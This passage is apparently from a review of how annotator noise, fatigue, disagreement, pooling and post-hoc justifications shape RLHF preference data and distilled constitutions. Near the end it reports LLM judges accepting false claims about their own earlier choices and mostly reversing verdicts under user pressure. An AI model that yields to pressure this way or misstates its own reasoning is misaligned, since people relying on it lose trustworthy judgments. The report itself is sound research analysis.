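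Developers can't easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, education, politics, religion, psychological measures and other traits predicted how inconsistent 97 PluriHarms annotators were, and found that these traits explained very little. In their model, about half of the remaining variation was between topics and only about a tenth was between annotators. Dropping whole annotators may therefore do little good, since someone who is inconsistent about privacy may be consistent about violence.

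Inattention would be a simpler explanation for all these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. They add that inconsistency depends on wording and content, which random carelessness wouldn't explain. The first point would be persuasive with numbers, but they give none. The second doesn't rule out inattention, because how closely people read also depends on the text. Few people study a greeting before rating it, and a sentence full of reactor terminology is easy to skim.

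Planned repeats would measure consistency more directly. In the cheapest scheme that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, annotators see 5% to 8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. Their example adds 500 repeats to a $5,000 budget for another $250. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is too few to judge individuals reliably. But 500 repeats pooled across annotators would measure, to within about four percentage points, how often people make the same choice twice. They would also give a first indication of which kinds of pairs people judge inconsistently.

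### Tired, practised or comparing

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. Such an effect can have several causes. If people labelling hate speech mark fewer posts as hateful towards the end of a session, they may be tired and no longer looking closely, they may have learned from practice which posts should count as hateful, or they may have just seen something so vicious that the next post seems mild.

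Researchers could distinguish these causes by giving each annotator the items in a different random order, with a break at a random point. Fatigue effects should grow during a session and shrink after the break. Learning effects should persist after the break and level off as annotators gain experience. Contrast effects depend on the items just before, so the same post should get a milder label after a vicious post than after a harmless one, whether it appears early or late. In a random order, contrast would mainly add random variation to the labels and wouldn't cause a steady decline.

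Fatigue, practice and contrast with earlier responses could all affect preference labels. Annotators may stop checking facts when they are tired, and with practice they may learn what reviewers accept. Contrast should have a weaker effect, because annotators compare the two responses with each other, but it could still change the standard they apply. After ten long answers with headings and bullet points, a plain paragraph may look unfinished. A principle such as "choose the well-structured response" would then partly reflect the responses that annotators had seen earlier in the session.

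There is very little direct evidence of fatigue in preference labelling. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, had five professional annotators choose between pairs of responses in the usual way and relabel a tenth of the pairs a week later. Their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.73, close to the figure in the memory study. Du also reports that the quality of their work fell by 0.08 per hour, but this is very weak evidence of a decline because there was only one group of five people and Du doesn't explain how quality was measured in this test.

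*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence, though from a different task. It followed three people through successive batches of sentiment labels and counted how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, with a clear trend for two of the three annotators. For those two, runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch onwards, in the same batches where agreement between annotators fell most steeply. This looks like inattentive labelling, although longer runs could also mean that the later batches contained more texts with the same sentiment.

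This check would be easier to interpret with preference labels. If software decides at random which response appears first, an annotator who reads both should choose "first" and "second" in a random-looking sequence, whatever she values. Runs of the same choice should then average two labels. If the average rose from two at the start of a shift to three at the end, the content of the responses couldn't explain the increase. Developers who record the order of labels and the position of responses already have the data to run this check.

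Like fatigue, prolonged strain might change what annotators choose. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that such strain, for instance from reading about abuse or suicide, may lead annotators to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that direct evidence from preference ranking "remains limited". Most of what is known about such strain comes from content moderation. They would treat labels that stayed stable over time, after controlling for changes in topic, model and guidelines, as evidence against the hypothesis.

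### Blurred principles and false ones

Unstable ratings can weaken a principle or replace it with a false one, depending on what annotators do when they aren't judging carefully. Suppose that in every pair one response is more accurate and the other is longer. Rested annotators choose the accurate one 70% of the time. After several hours they are too tired to check facts, and half of all labels come from this period.

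If the tired annotators choose at random, the accurate response wins 60% of the time overall. The labels still support "choose the more accurate response", but less strongly. If the tired annotators instead choose the longer response 80% of the time, the accurate one wins only 20% of their labels and 45% of all labels. The rule that best fits the whole dataset is then "choose the longer response", although the same people usually reject longer responses when rested.

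The shift doesn't have to be this large to matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the overall probability of choosing a response as

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the probability under normal conditions, f is the share of labels that annotators give in the altered state, and δ is how much that state changes the probability. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing a certain kind of response. If annotators would normally be indifferent, that response now wins 53% of the time. A rule favouring comforting responses could pass ICAI's filter with 53% accuracy. It would be a weak rule, but many distilled principles are only a little more accurate than that.

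Shared working conditions can also make such a rule seem better supported than it is. Annotators at one vendor may work the same schedule and see the same distressing material, so their labels are not fully independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, so the 48 is only an illustration. A researcher who treated all 1,000 as independent could easily mistake the effects of temporary conditions at one vendor for a general preference.

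Even random choices can distort a constitution if they are more common on some questions than on others. For example, annotators might favour the tactful response 65% of the time and the concise one 65% of the time when they read carefully. Suppose they find conciseness easy to judge, but tact so hard that they choose at random on half of those pairs. The rule about tact then matches only 57.5% of the labels. If each rule applies to 100 pairs, ICAI's count of correct minus incorrect votes is 30 for conciseness and 15 for tact. With room for only five principles, the one about tact is more likely to be left out, even though these annotators value both equally.

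## Disagreement between annotators and between groups

When several people label the same pair of responses, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. A unanimous vote and a narrow one then produce the same label, so principles distilled from these labels can't show how much the annotators disagreed. The individual labels do show this, and they can also help identify where a pattern came from. An artifact that affects everyone in the same way, such as a shared guideline, should make annotators agree more, whereas different values should make them disagree. But careless choices also cause disagreement, so a split vote doesn't necessarily reflect a conflict of values.

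### Pairs that divide annotators

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Only pooled labels had been public before. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and could call one slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately on a five-point scale. The researchers treated a one-point gap between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

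The researchers counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 15% of the MultiPref test pairs and 12% of the HelpSteer2 test pairs.

These figures alone don't show that people want different things. The small repeat test with ChatGPT users was consistent with annotators who pick their favourite 80% of the time. Four such annotators with the same favourite would still split on 59% of pairs. Requiring a significant preference should remove many of these accidental splits, but probably not all.

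The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed the causes of disagreement. Three of them then independently classified 50 more pairs from each, with moderate chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The first column roughly sorts the causes by likely source and is not part of the researchers' taxonomy.

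| Likely source | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Taste | Layout | 20 | 32 |
| Taste | Creative style | 14 | 22 |
| Taste, or a guess about the user | Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Values | Safety concerns | 16 | 0 |
| Values | Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Values | Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Unclear | What the model says it can't do | 4 | 4 |
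| Unclear prompt | Two readings of the request | 20 | 22 |
| Error | Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14 | 24 |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, which complicates the finding that annotators favour longer answers. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. If every annotator had used length as a shortcut, they should have clearly favoured the long response. Some annotators may have wanted the short answer, or some may have read both responses while others skimmed.

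Disagreements over unclear prompts are different because the annotators might agree if they knew what the user meant. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a type of database. In one response, the assistant introduces itself as a server in ordinary prose, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. The user presumably knew which they wanted, but the annotators had to guess. Disagreements about technical level can have the same source. An annotator who prefers the simpler explanation of Schrödinger's cat may just think the user knows little physics.

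Annotators sometimes disagree because some miss a mistake or consider it minor. In a HelpSteer2 pair about finding a generator of a mathematical group, one response recommends an algorithm for factoring numbers and the other an algorithm for listing primes. Neither algorithm solves the problem, so annotators can't have preferred either response because it was correct. Better fact-checking should reduce disagreements of this kind, but not those about taste.

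The shares also depend on the prompts. Pairs in which both responses are refusals make up 20% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so its annotators saw many more refusals.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their examples make this plausible, but the researchers assigned the causes themselves without asking the annotators. Random clicking can't be detected from the text of the responses, so if the two responses differed in length, as most do, a researcher could easily attribute the disagreement to length. Their taxonomy of causes therefore probably understates how many disagreements come from carelessness, although we can't tell from the data by how much.

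### What pooling does to a split vote

The researchers trained a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on MultiPref's majority labels. When no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, the model gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 0.79. The figure was 0.80 on diverging pairs and 0.82 on pairs with significant preferences in both directions. The model was as confident about pairs that divided annotators as about pairs they agreed on. Training it on every individual label lowered all three figures to between 0.66 and 0.69, but they still didn't distinguish the divided pairs from the agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less confident about diverging pairs, at 0.72 compared with 0.75.

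The researchers also trained a model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response instead of a single number. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the standard model, at 66%. Given one diverging pair and one high-agreement pair, it would pick out the diverging one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable from the text. This could be because certain features, such as length or a refusal, divide people, or because some texts are harder to judge.

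LLM judges had the same difficulty as the standard reward model. On MultiPref, a judge that could declare a tie named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of high-agreement pairs. This matters for distilled principles because ICAI relies on an LLM judge and a single label per pair. A principle whose preferred response wins three to one on every pair gets the same reconstruction accuracy as one whose preferred response always wins unanimously.

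### More than one acceptable answer

A preference label can also suggest a conflict where there is none, because choosing one response doesn't mean rejecting the other. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. Someone might accept either answer but would have to pick one in a forced choice.

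The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge model responses to prompts based on local online discussions, about topics such as religion, language and working conditions. Each of 107 prompts had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. They could accept all of them or none. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three participants. A label recording only the most accepted response would not have shown that a majority also accepted another.

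Chua and colleagues take this as evidence that several responses can be valid from different cultural or practical points of view. The 79% is weaker support for that than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses approved by a majority. The high acceptance rate therefore explains almost all of the figure, which would be much the same whether participants saw merit in several points of view or had no strong opinion.

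The written justifications are more helpful. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice. Two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations, which seems like a thoughtful reason to approve of it. But the researchers chose this example and a few others as illustrations, so it is unclear how typical they are.

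Forced choices can make a slight preference look like a rule, whatever the participants' reasons were. If someone finds both practical and balanced advice acceptable but slightly prefers the practical kind, a hundred forced choices could yield the principle "choose practical advice over balanced advice". A developer might then train the model to avoid balanced advice, which that person would have been happy to receive.

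### Annotators who are recognisable

If disagreement came only from random error, annotators would be interchangeable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using two datasets in which the same four people labelled every item and explained each decision. In one, annotators judged whether a first sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. For the pair "He's a bad lot" and "He's a dishonest person", an annotator explained that bad people can be honest or dishonest.

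The researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding and removed the part that resembled the two sentences, since people who explain the same item tend to mention the same things. They trained a classifier to recognise the annotators on 250 items and tested it on 250 others. It identified the annotator 57% of the time from one label and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 embeddings.

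This is good evidence that the annotators differed in lasting ways, and it shows why single labels are a poor basis for studying individuals. It is less clear which differences the classifier relied on. The annotators had different writing habits, including how long their explanations were and how often they used words such as "might". They were still almost perfectly recognisable after the researchers removed what such measured features could predict, so the classifier probably also relied on how they reasoned.

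A lasting way of reasoning isn't necessarily a value, though. One annotator may take "implies" to mean strict logical proof while another takes it to mean what a sensible reader would assume, just as annotators may read "helpful" differently. Preference labels also contain much less information than these annotations, since most come without an explanation. To recognise an annotator's preferences from her choices alone, researchers need many pairs to estimate how much weight she gives to particular features.

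### A separate weight for each annotator

Movva and colleagues did this with WIMHF's features on Community Alignment, where many annotators labelled enough pairs to be studied individually. They changed the method's usual regression so that each annotator a has a separate weight for a feature:

Pr(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β_a·z + γ·ℓ), where β_a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

As before, z is how much more of the feature response A has, and ℓ is the difference in length. The individual weights β_a are assumed to follow a bell curve with average β and standard deviation τ. If τ is close to zero, everyone gives the feature about the same weight. Movva and colleagues call the feature subjective if τ is large, meaning that people weight it differently. The estimate allows for chance variation in weights based on limited data.

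The table shows the five most subjective features. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of annotators whose preference would go against the average if the bell curve were accurate.

| Feature | Average weight (β) | Spread (τ) | Share with the opposite preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, not a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19 |
| Drafts written as prose, without a template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13 |
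| Concrete suggestions, no ethical reframing | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11 |

The choice between lists and paragraphs divides annotators far more than any other feature. Paragraphs are the least popular feature in the dataset on average, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of annotators prefer them. A constitution distilled from everyone's pooled labels would favour lists despite this minority. By contrast, emphasising outdoor activities had an average weight of −0.02 and a spread of 0.07, so hardly anyone cared about it either way.

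The 18% appears to come from the bell curve rather than a count of people, so it is less certain than it sounds. If half the annotators had a weight of −0.74 and the other half ignored layout, the average would be −0.37 and the standard deviation 0.37. A bell curve with those values would put 16% of annotators on the side of paragraphs, although none of them preferred paragraphs. Inattentive annotators could have a similar effect, since their weights are close to zero for every feature.

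The differences between annotators seem to be real, even if the estimate of their exact share isn't reliable. When the researchers estimated the spreads separately in two random halves of the annotators, the features ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.77). Fitting the weight for lists to each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, also improved predictions of their other choices. The improvement was only about 1%, but it came from adjusting a single feature.

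### A constitution that fits nobody

Pooling labels can do more than hide a minority. Suppose two equally large groups label pairs of responses to people who have lost a relative, and researchers then test three principles on the labels. The invented figures show how often each principle, when it applies, matches a group's choices.

| Principle | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
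| Choose the response that affirms the user's faith | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Choose the more detailed response | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Choose the response with a list | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The pooled figures misrepresent both groups. They show no preference about whether a response affirms people's faith, but this is the strongest consideration for group 2 and ties for the strongest in group 1. The groups' choices cancel out, so ICAI would give the principle a score of zero and rank it last. The pooled figures also show a mild preference for detail, but one group strongly favours it and the other usually rejects it. The pooled preference for lists is equally mild and is the only one of the three results that describes both groups correctly, though group 1 cares about lists least of the three.

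More labels from the same mixture of people wouldn't help, but a different mixture would change the list of principles. If group 1 supplied 70% of the labels, the principle about detail would match 72% of them, the one about faith 66%, and the one about lists still 60%. The constitution would then include a principle in favor of affirming the user's faith, even though no one in either group had changed their mind.

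### Two regions in PRISM

The make-up of an annotator pool can determine which principles emerge, so an obvious next step is to distil a separate constitution for each group. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two groups of PRISM participants, each born in a different region. The first group ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and the second ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low.

The researchers formed the first group from 30 pairs in which a participant had preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and the second from 80 pairs in which a participant had preferred another model to Llama-2-7b. The first group's constitutions favoured concise responses. The second group's were more varied but often favoured more detailed descriptions. Each group's constitutions helped GPT-4o reproduce that group's choices but transferred poorly to the other group's. However, the researchers had no separate test data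 for either group.

Besides the small samples, the selection of pairs is a problem. Mistral-7b wins every pair in the first set, so any rule that describes how its responses differ from those of other models will fit the labels. If Mistral-7b tends to write briefly, "choose the more concise response" would emerge from the choices of anyone who preferred its responses, regardless of where they were born. Likewise, the second set could yield rules about whatever Llama-2-7b does badly. The poor transfer between groups doesn't show whether the rules reflect the annotators or the models, because the two sets differ in both.

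A better test would include a comparison group. Researchers could also extract constitutions from pairs in which people from other regions preferred Mistral-7b, and check whether concision is less prominent in those constitutions. They should also include the pairs that Mistral-7b lost. The explanation would be much more convincing if people from the first region chose concise responses more often than others did, even when neither response came from Mistral-7b.

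Even then, it would be a finding about PRISM's participants, not about a culture. Each participant wrote their own prompts, and each prompt has labels from only one person. If people from one region asked more factual questions, they might have wanted shorter answers for that reason alone. The sample could also differ from the region's population in age, education or experience with chatbots, any of which might affect how much detail people want.

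### Differences within and between countries

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the weight of each feature in the Community Alignment dataset varied with annotators' characteristics, and found many cases in which it did. The preference for lists varied with age, education and gender. The weights of two features varied with country: traditional, cautious choices that respect authority, and gradual preparation before taking action. The weight of cultural or spiritual reflections varied with political views.

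They report the statistical significance of these differences but not their direction or size, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be significant. The analysis also covered only English prompts. Most of Community Alignment is in other languages, so the Italians or Brazilians who chose to write in English may not be typical of annotators from their countries.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who created Community Alignment, also ran a separate survey with much better samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in their own language and chose among four responses to each. One was a language model's default answer. The other three were selected by hand to include a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite values.

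The analysis used two scales that explain much of the variation in a long-running global survey of values. One contrasts traditional and religious beliefs with reason and social change, and the other contrasts physical and economic security with individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's average positions clustered around the balanced point, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. A constitution distilled for "Indian users" or "French users" would therefore pool people who differ a good deal, just as a global one does.

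Chance probably accounts for some of this spread. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, each person's position on a scale would depend on about seven choices. Someone who chose at random among the three hand-picked answers would land at least 0.2 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale about a quarter of the time. The survey may therefore make people look somewhat more varied than they are.

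The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both reason and autonomy, and their range of positions matched only 41% of the people's. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards tradition and security. The researchers averaged each model's position over all the prompts, so chance affected the models less than the people. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much more varied people are, but chance can't explain why nearly all the models leaned the same way in English.

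Another of their experiments shows that this limits what even a perfectly representative pool of annotators could reveal. They kept PRISM's prompts and original responses but replaced the human labels with those of a GPT-4o judge that always chose the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. They then trained models on these labels to test whether the models would learn that value.

The fine-tuned models hardly learned to favour tradition. The judge preferred their answers to the original models' answers only about half the time. When the models were trained on new responses to the same prompts, written to express diverse values, the win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. The judge's values hadn't changed, so the responses made the difference. If labels from such a single-minded judge couldn't teach a model to favour tradition using the original responses, labels from a cross-section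 of the public are unlikely to do so. A constitution that doesn't mention tradition is therefore weak evidence that people don't care about it.

### Who labels and how they label

A skewed pool of annotators is a different problem from an artifact of the labelling process. If a pool has too many young graduates, the labels may reflect those graduates' values accurately, and the mistake is to attribute those values to everyone. But when a guideline tells annotators to prefer detailed answers, the labels may not reflect even the annotators' own values.

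The remedies also differ. A developer who knows that group 1 supplied 70% of the labels but makes up half of the population can give its labels less weight. In the invented example, this would bring the match for the principle about detail back down from 72% to 60%. Reweighting would not correct for a guideline that had raised both groups' preference for detail. It also can't recover the views of people the vendor never hired, or of people whose labels the developer discarded because they disagreed with the rest.

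The two problems can be hard to separate because different groups often work under different conditions. Community Alignment paid annotators an hourly rate that depended on their education and country. If graduates and non-graduates differ in how much they like lists, the cause could be their tastes, or it could be that better-paid annotators read more carefully. Instructions can also affect groups differently. Jakobsen and colleagues found political differences under some guidelines but not others.

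When groups label the same responses, differences between their labels can't come from differences in what they were shown. PRISM and HH-RLHF don't allow this comparison because each prompt has only one annotator, but Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people labelled. To rule out the effects of pay and instructions as well, researchers would have to pay everyone equally and randomly assign members of each group to work with or without a guideline. Suppose graduates favoured lists more than non-graduates did, but only among annotators who had received the guideline. The gap would then come from how the two groups responded to the guideline, and a constitution distilled for each group would wrongly present it as a difference in taste.

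## Whether annotators' stated reasons settle the matter

Labels can show that two groups prefer different responses, but not why. Asking annotators for their reasons can help, as *Beyond Preferences* shows with an example from HelpSteer2. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask what this means. The preferred response is longer and lists the words it can't interpret, so a language model asked to infer a rule from the label might well propose one about completeness. But the annotator's stated concern was tone, since they wrote that the other response seemed "a little snarky" and that its request to rephrase in English was dismissive.

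### Explanations that match the features

Movva and colleagues used the written explanations in Community Alignment to check the features that WIMHF had found by comparing responses. For each of 5,000 random pairs, an LLM judge read the annotator's explanation and descriptions of the four features active for that pair, meaning the main differences WIMHF had detected between the responses. The explanation mentioned at least one of them in 60.4% of cases. When the judge instead received four random features that were inactive for the pair, it found a match in 33.3% of cases. (A figure caption gives 59.9% and 33.7%.)

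WIMHF never used the annotators' explanations, so they are good evidence that its features describe differences people notice. Some annotators also explained why a feature mattered to them. One chose a cycling route because its list format made it easier to read and understand.

The test is much weaker evidence of what caused the choices. The judge was told to ignore direction, so an annotator who enjoyed a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". WIMHF also identifies active features without using the labels. Someone who chose on impulse and then searched for a reason would probably mention a visible difference between the responses, which would also count as a match.

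The unmatched 40% could have several causes. Many explanations are brief, the judge had to reject loose matches, and WIMHF has only 32 features for the whole dataset. One annotator praised a response for its wide range of interesting content, which is a good reason but matched none of that pair's active features. Some annotators may have been unaware of what influenced them, but the test can't show how many.

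The explanations could help settle the narrower question of whether annotators rejected answers about sustainability because the theme was irrelevant, as Movva and colleagues inferred from the response pairs. If so, annotators explaining those choices should often say that the answer was off topic and seldom object to environmentalism. One published explanation fits this account. An annotator praised a response about a restaurant in Barcelona, where the theme was relevant, for including local and sustainable ingredients. One example is weak evidence, but Community Alignment contains enough explanations to count how often annotators gave each reason.

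### Principles built from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* introduces Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), a method from Duke University that starts from reasons people wrote, whereas ICAI has a model generate possible reasons. GCAI uses justifications for particular choices from HelpSteer2 and statements from PRISM about how participants thought AI should behave in general, which they wrote before talking to any of the models.

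For the justifications, a language model first rewrites each one as a generally applicable principle, or several if it contains distinct ideas. The algorithm then groups similar principles, and a model summarises the five most central ones in each group. Finally, a model decides which response in each pair every summary favours, and the algorithm compares these verdicts with the labels:

score = correct verdicts / (pairs to which the principle applies + 9)

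The added 9 penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on 9 of 10 pairs scores 0.47, while one that is right on 120 of 200 scores 0.57. But a principle that is right on 45 of 50 pairs scores 0.76, so GCAI can still rank an accurate principle that applies to a modest number of pairs above a less accurate one that applies to almost all of them.

The PRISM statements don't refer to particular responses, so GCAI can't test them against labels. It splits each statement into separate principles and groups them with a method designed to represent different sets of values fairly. It then ranks the groups by how similar their principles are, as a rough proxy for consensus. The final constitution takes five principles from each source.

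The researchers recruited 101 people in the United States to judge the results, and 51 of them compared the GCAI constitution with one that ICAI produced from the same HelpSteer2 data. The table shows how many favoured each.

| Question | GCAI | ICAI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which do you personally prefer? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which do you prefer for governing AI? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
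| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Which could a diverse community accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 people rated principles one at a time, and GCAI's advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale, their average personal agreement was 4.57 for ICAI's principles and 4.44 for GCAI's, which was not a statistically significant difference. The clearest difference, on fairness, favoured ICAI. The researchers conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole. This is plausible, since each of ICAI's principles is unobjectionable by itself, but the list has two asking for detailed content, two asking for clear structure, and none about truth or harm.

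The survey can't show that the annotators' reasons improved the constitution, because GCAI also used the PRISM statements. Judging by their content, the principles about accuracy, impartiality, kindness and avoiding harm came from PRISM, and these were mostly what participants said they liked. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred GCAI. The HelpSteer2 justifications were unlikely to supply such principles, since NVIDIA had excluded unsafe content before annotation. Words about fairness appear in 0.7% of those justifications and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. A fairer test would compare ICAI with a version of GCAI that used only the justifications.

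The survey participants were also not the people who had written the reasons. Their approval shows that they liked the constitution, but it doesn't show that the constitution accurately describes anyone's choices. The researchers accept that several constitutions could still explain the same data, and they call GCAI's output a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify.

### What the published justifications contain

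Other researchers could run the fairer test with NVIDIA's data. HelpSteer2-Preference includes 24,698 usable justifications, which average about four sentences. HelpSteer3-Preference has over 40,000 samples. Several annotators labelled each sample and had to justify their choice in a sentence or two.

Wang and colleagues removed some useful evidence when they cleaned the HelpSteer2 justifications. They excluded the 7.6% that did not state which response was better. In some of these, annotators had written that the responses were equal, although the form didn't let them record a tie. Their labels look like preferences, and only the excluded text shows that they may not have been.

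Wang and colleagues also tested whether the justifications helped a model predict which response was better. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. In the benchmark's difficult chat category, which was closest to the training data, the model that wrote justifications did better, scoring 82.2 against 80.0. So the justifications may contain something useful about ordinary responses that doesn't carry over to maths or code. But the differences are small, and a justification can help a model predict an annotator's choice even if it wasn't the cause of that choice.

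### Reasons for choices people didn't make

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position, and they instead described differences between the stockings.

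Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their behavior by naming whatever seems a plausible cause, which gives the right answer when the real cause is both plausible and easy to notice. An annotator who rejects a response for an obvious error can probably say so accurately. But if she tends to choose the response she read last, or the longer one when she is tired, she is more likely to say that it was clearer or more complete. Stated reasons may therefore be least reliable about artifacts such as the effects of order and length, which researchers most want to detect.

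Wu tested people's explanations in preference labelling itself. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants their chosen response alone on a new page and asked them to justify choosing it. In four of these cases per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

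One pair of responses was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose a response about the planet Venus, then saw the other response, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised the second response for "specific and accurate information" and mentioned the planet's brightness in the night sky.

Such cases were less common than the 91% rate of undetected swaps might suggest. Language models sorted the justifications by which response they described, and Wu reports that people checked the results. Only 21% clearly described the swapped response, while 34.5% described the response the participant had really chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. Another 35.5% were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Among the undetected cases with identifiable content, 62% of justifications matched the real choice. Some of these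 participants may have been writing from memory without rereading the page. Nine people who never reported a swap while working described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some participants noticed but did not object.

The 91% is also not an error rate for preference labels, because participants had already chosen when the responses were swapped, and annotation platforms don't normally swap responses. Wu concludes in the abstract that the context in which people give their preferences shapes the labels without being noticed. That may be true, but the experiments on instructions and layout are better evidence for it, since this one changed only what people saw after choosing.

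It does show that some people can produce a specific reason by finding something to praise in a response. Justifications for undetected swaps were indistinguishable from ordinary ones in length and timing. A researcher reading a published justification therefore can't easily tell whether the stated reason influenced the annotator's choice or the annotator found it afterwards.

The problem may be smaller when annotators have firm views. Many of Wu's pairs were probably hard to choose between, since participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed 13% of swaps between face photographs at the time, but between a third and a half of reversals of their stated moral attitudes. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both responses on screen, which should make a swap easier to notice.

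### LLM judges and reversed labels

Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu had 15 language models choose between responses and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

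Some models seemed to rely on their earlier explanation to detect the mistake. When Wu had the models give only a choice at first, four of the 15 accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although its original choice was still in the conversation. Six models remained nearly perfect without an earlier explanation.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but told the model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. This doesn't show that the models misremembered their choices, and a judge could have good reason to reconsider. But it does show that a model's reasons can follow the user's opinion, which is another problem for methods that use model-written rationales to explain human choices. The models included GPT-4o-mini and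 Llama 3.3, so newer judges may behave differently.

Wu then tested how reward models respond to wrong labels by randomly reversing some labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing 16.3% of them halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected responses, while halving the gap for a larger model took 32.6%. The small model's accuracy fell much less, by 2.5 percentage points with 20% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious damage.

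The smaller gap is less alarming than it sounds, because it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators pick response A over response B 90% of the time, A's score should be about 2.2 higher than B's. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random leaves A with 74% of them, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.05, roughly half the original, with A still ahead.

Wrong labels do more harm if they are concentrated on close pairs. Reversing the 30% of labels where the model's preference was weakest nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% where it was strongest left the signal largely intact. This probably overstates the effect of uncertain annotators, who would get only about half of the close pairs "wrong".

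In a side result, reversing 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation between a response's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. The reversals did not favour long responses, and no annotator had changed their mind. A reward model can therefore come to rely more on length simply because its labels are noisier.

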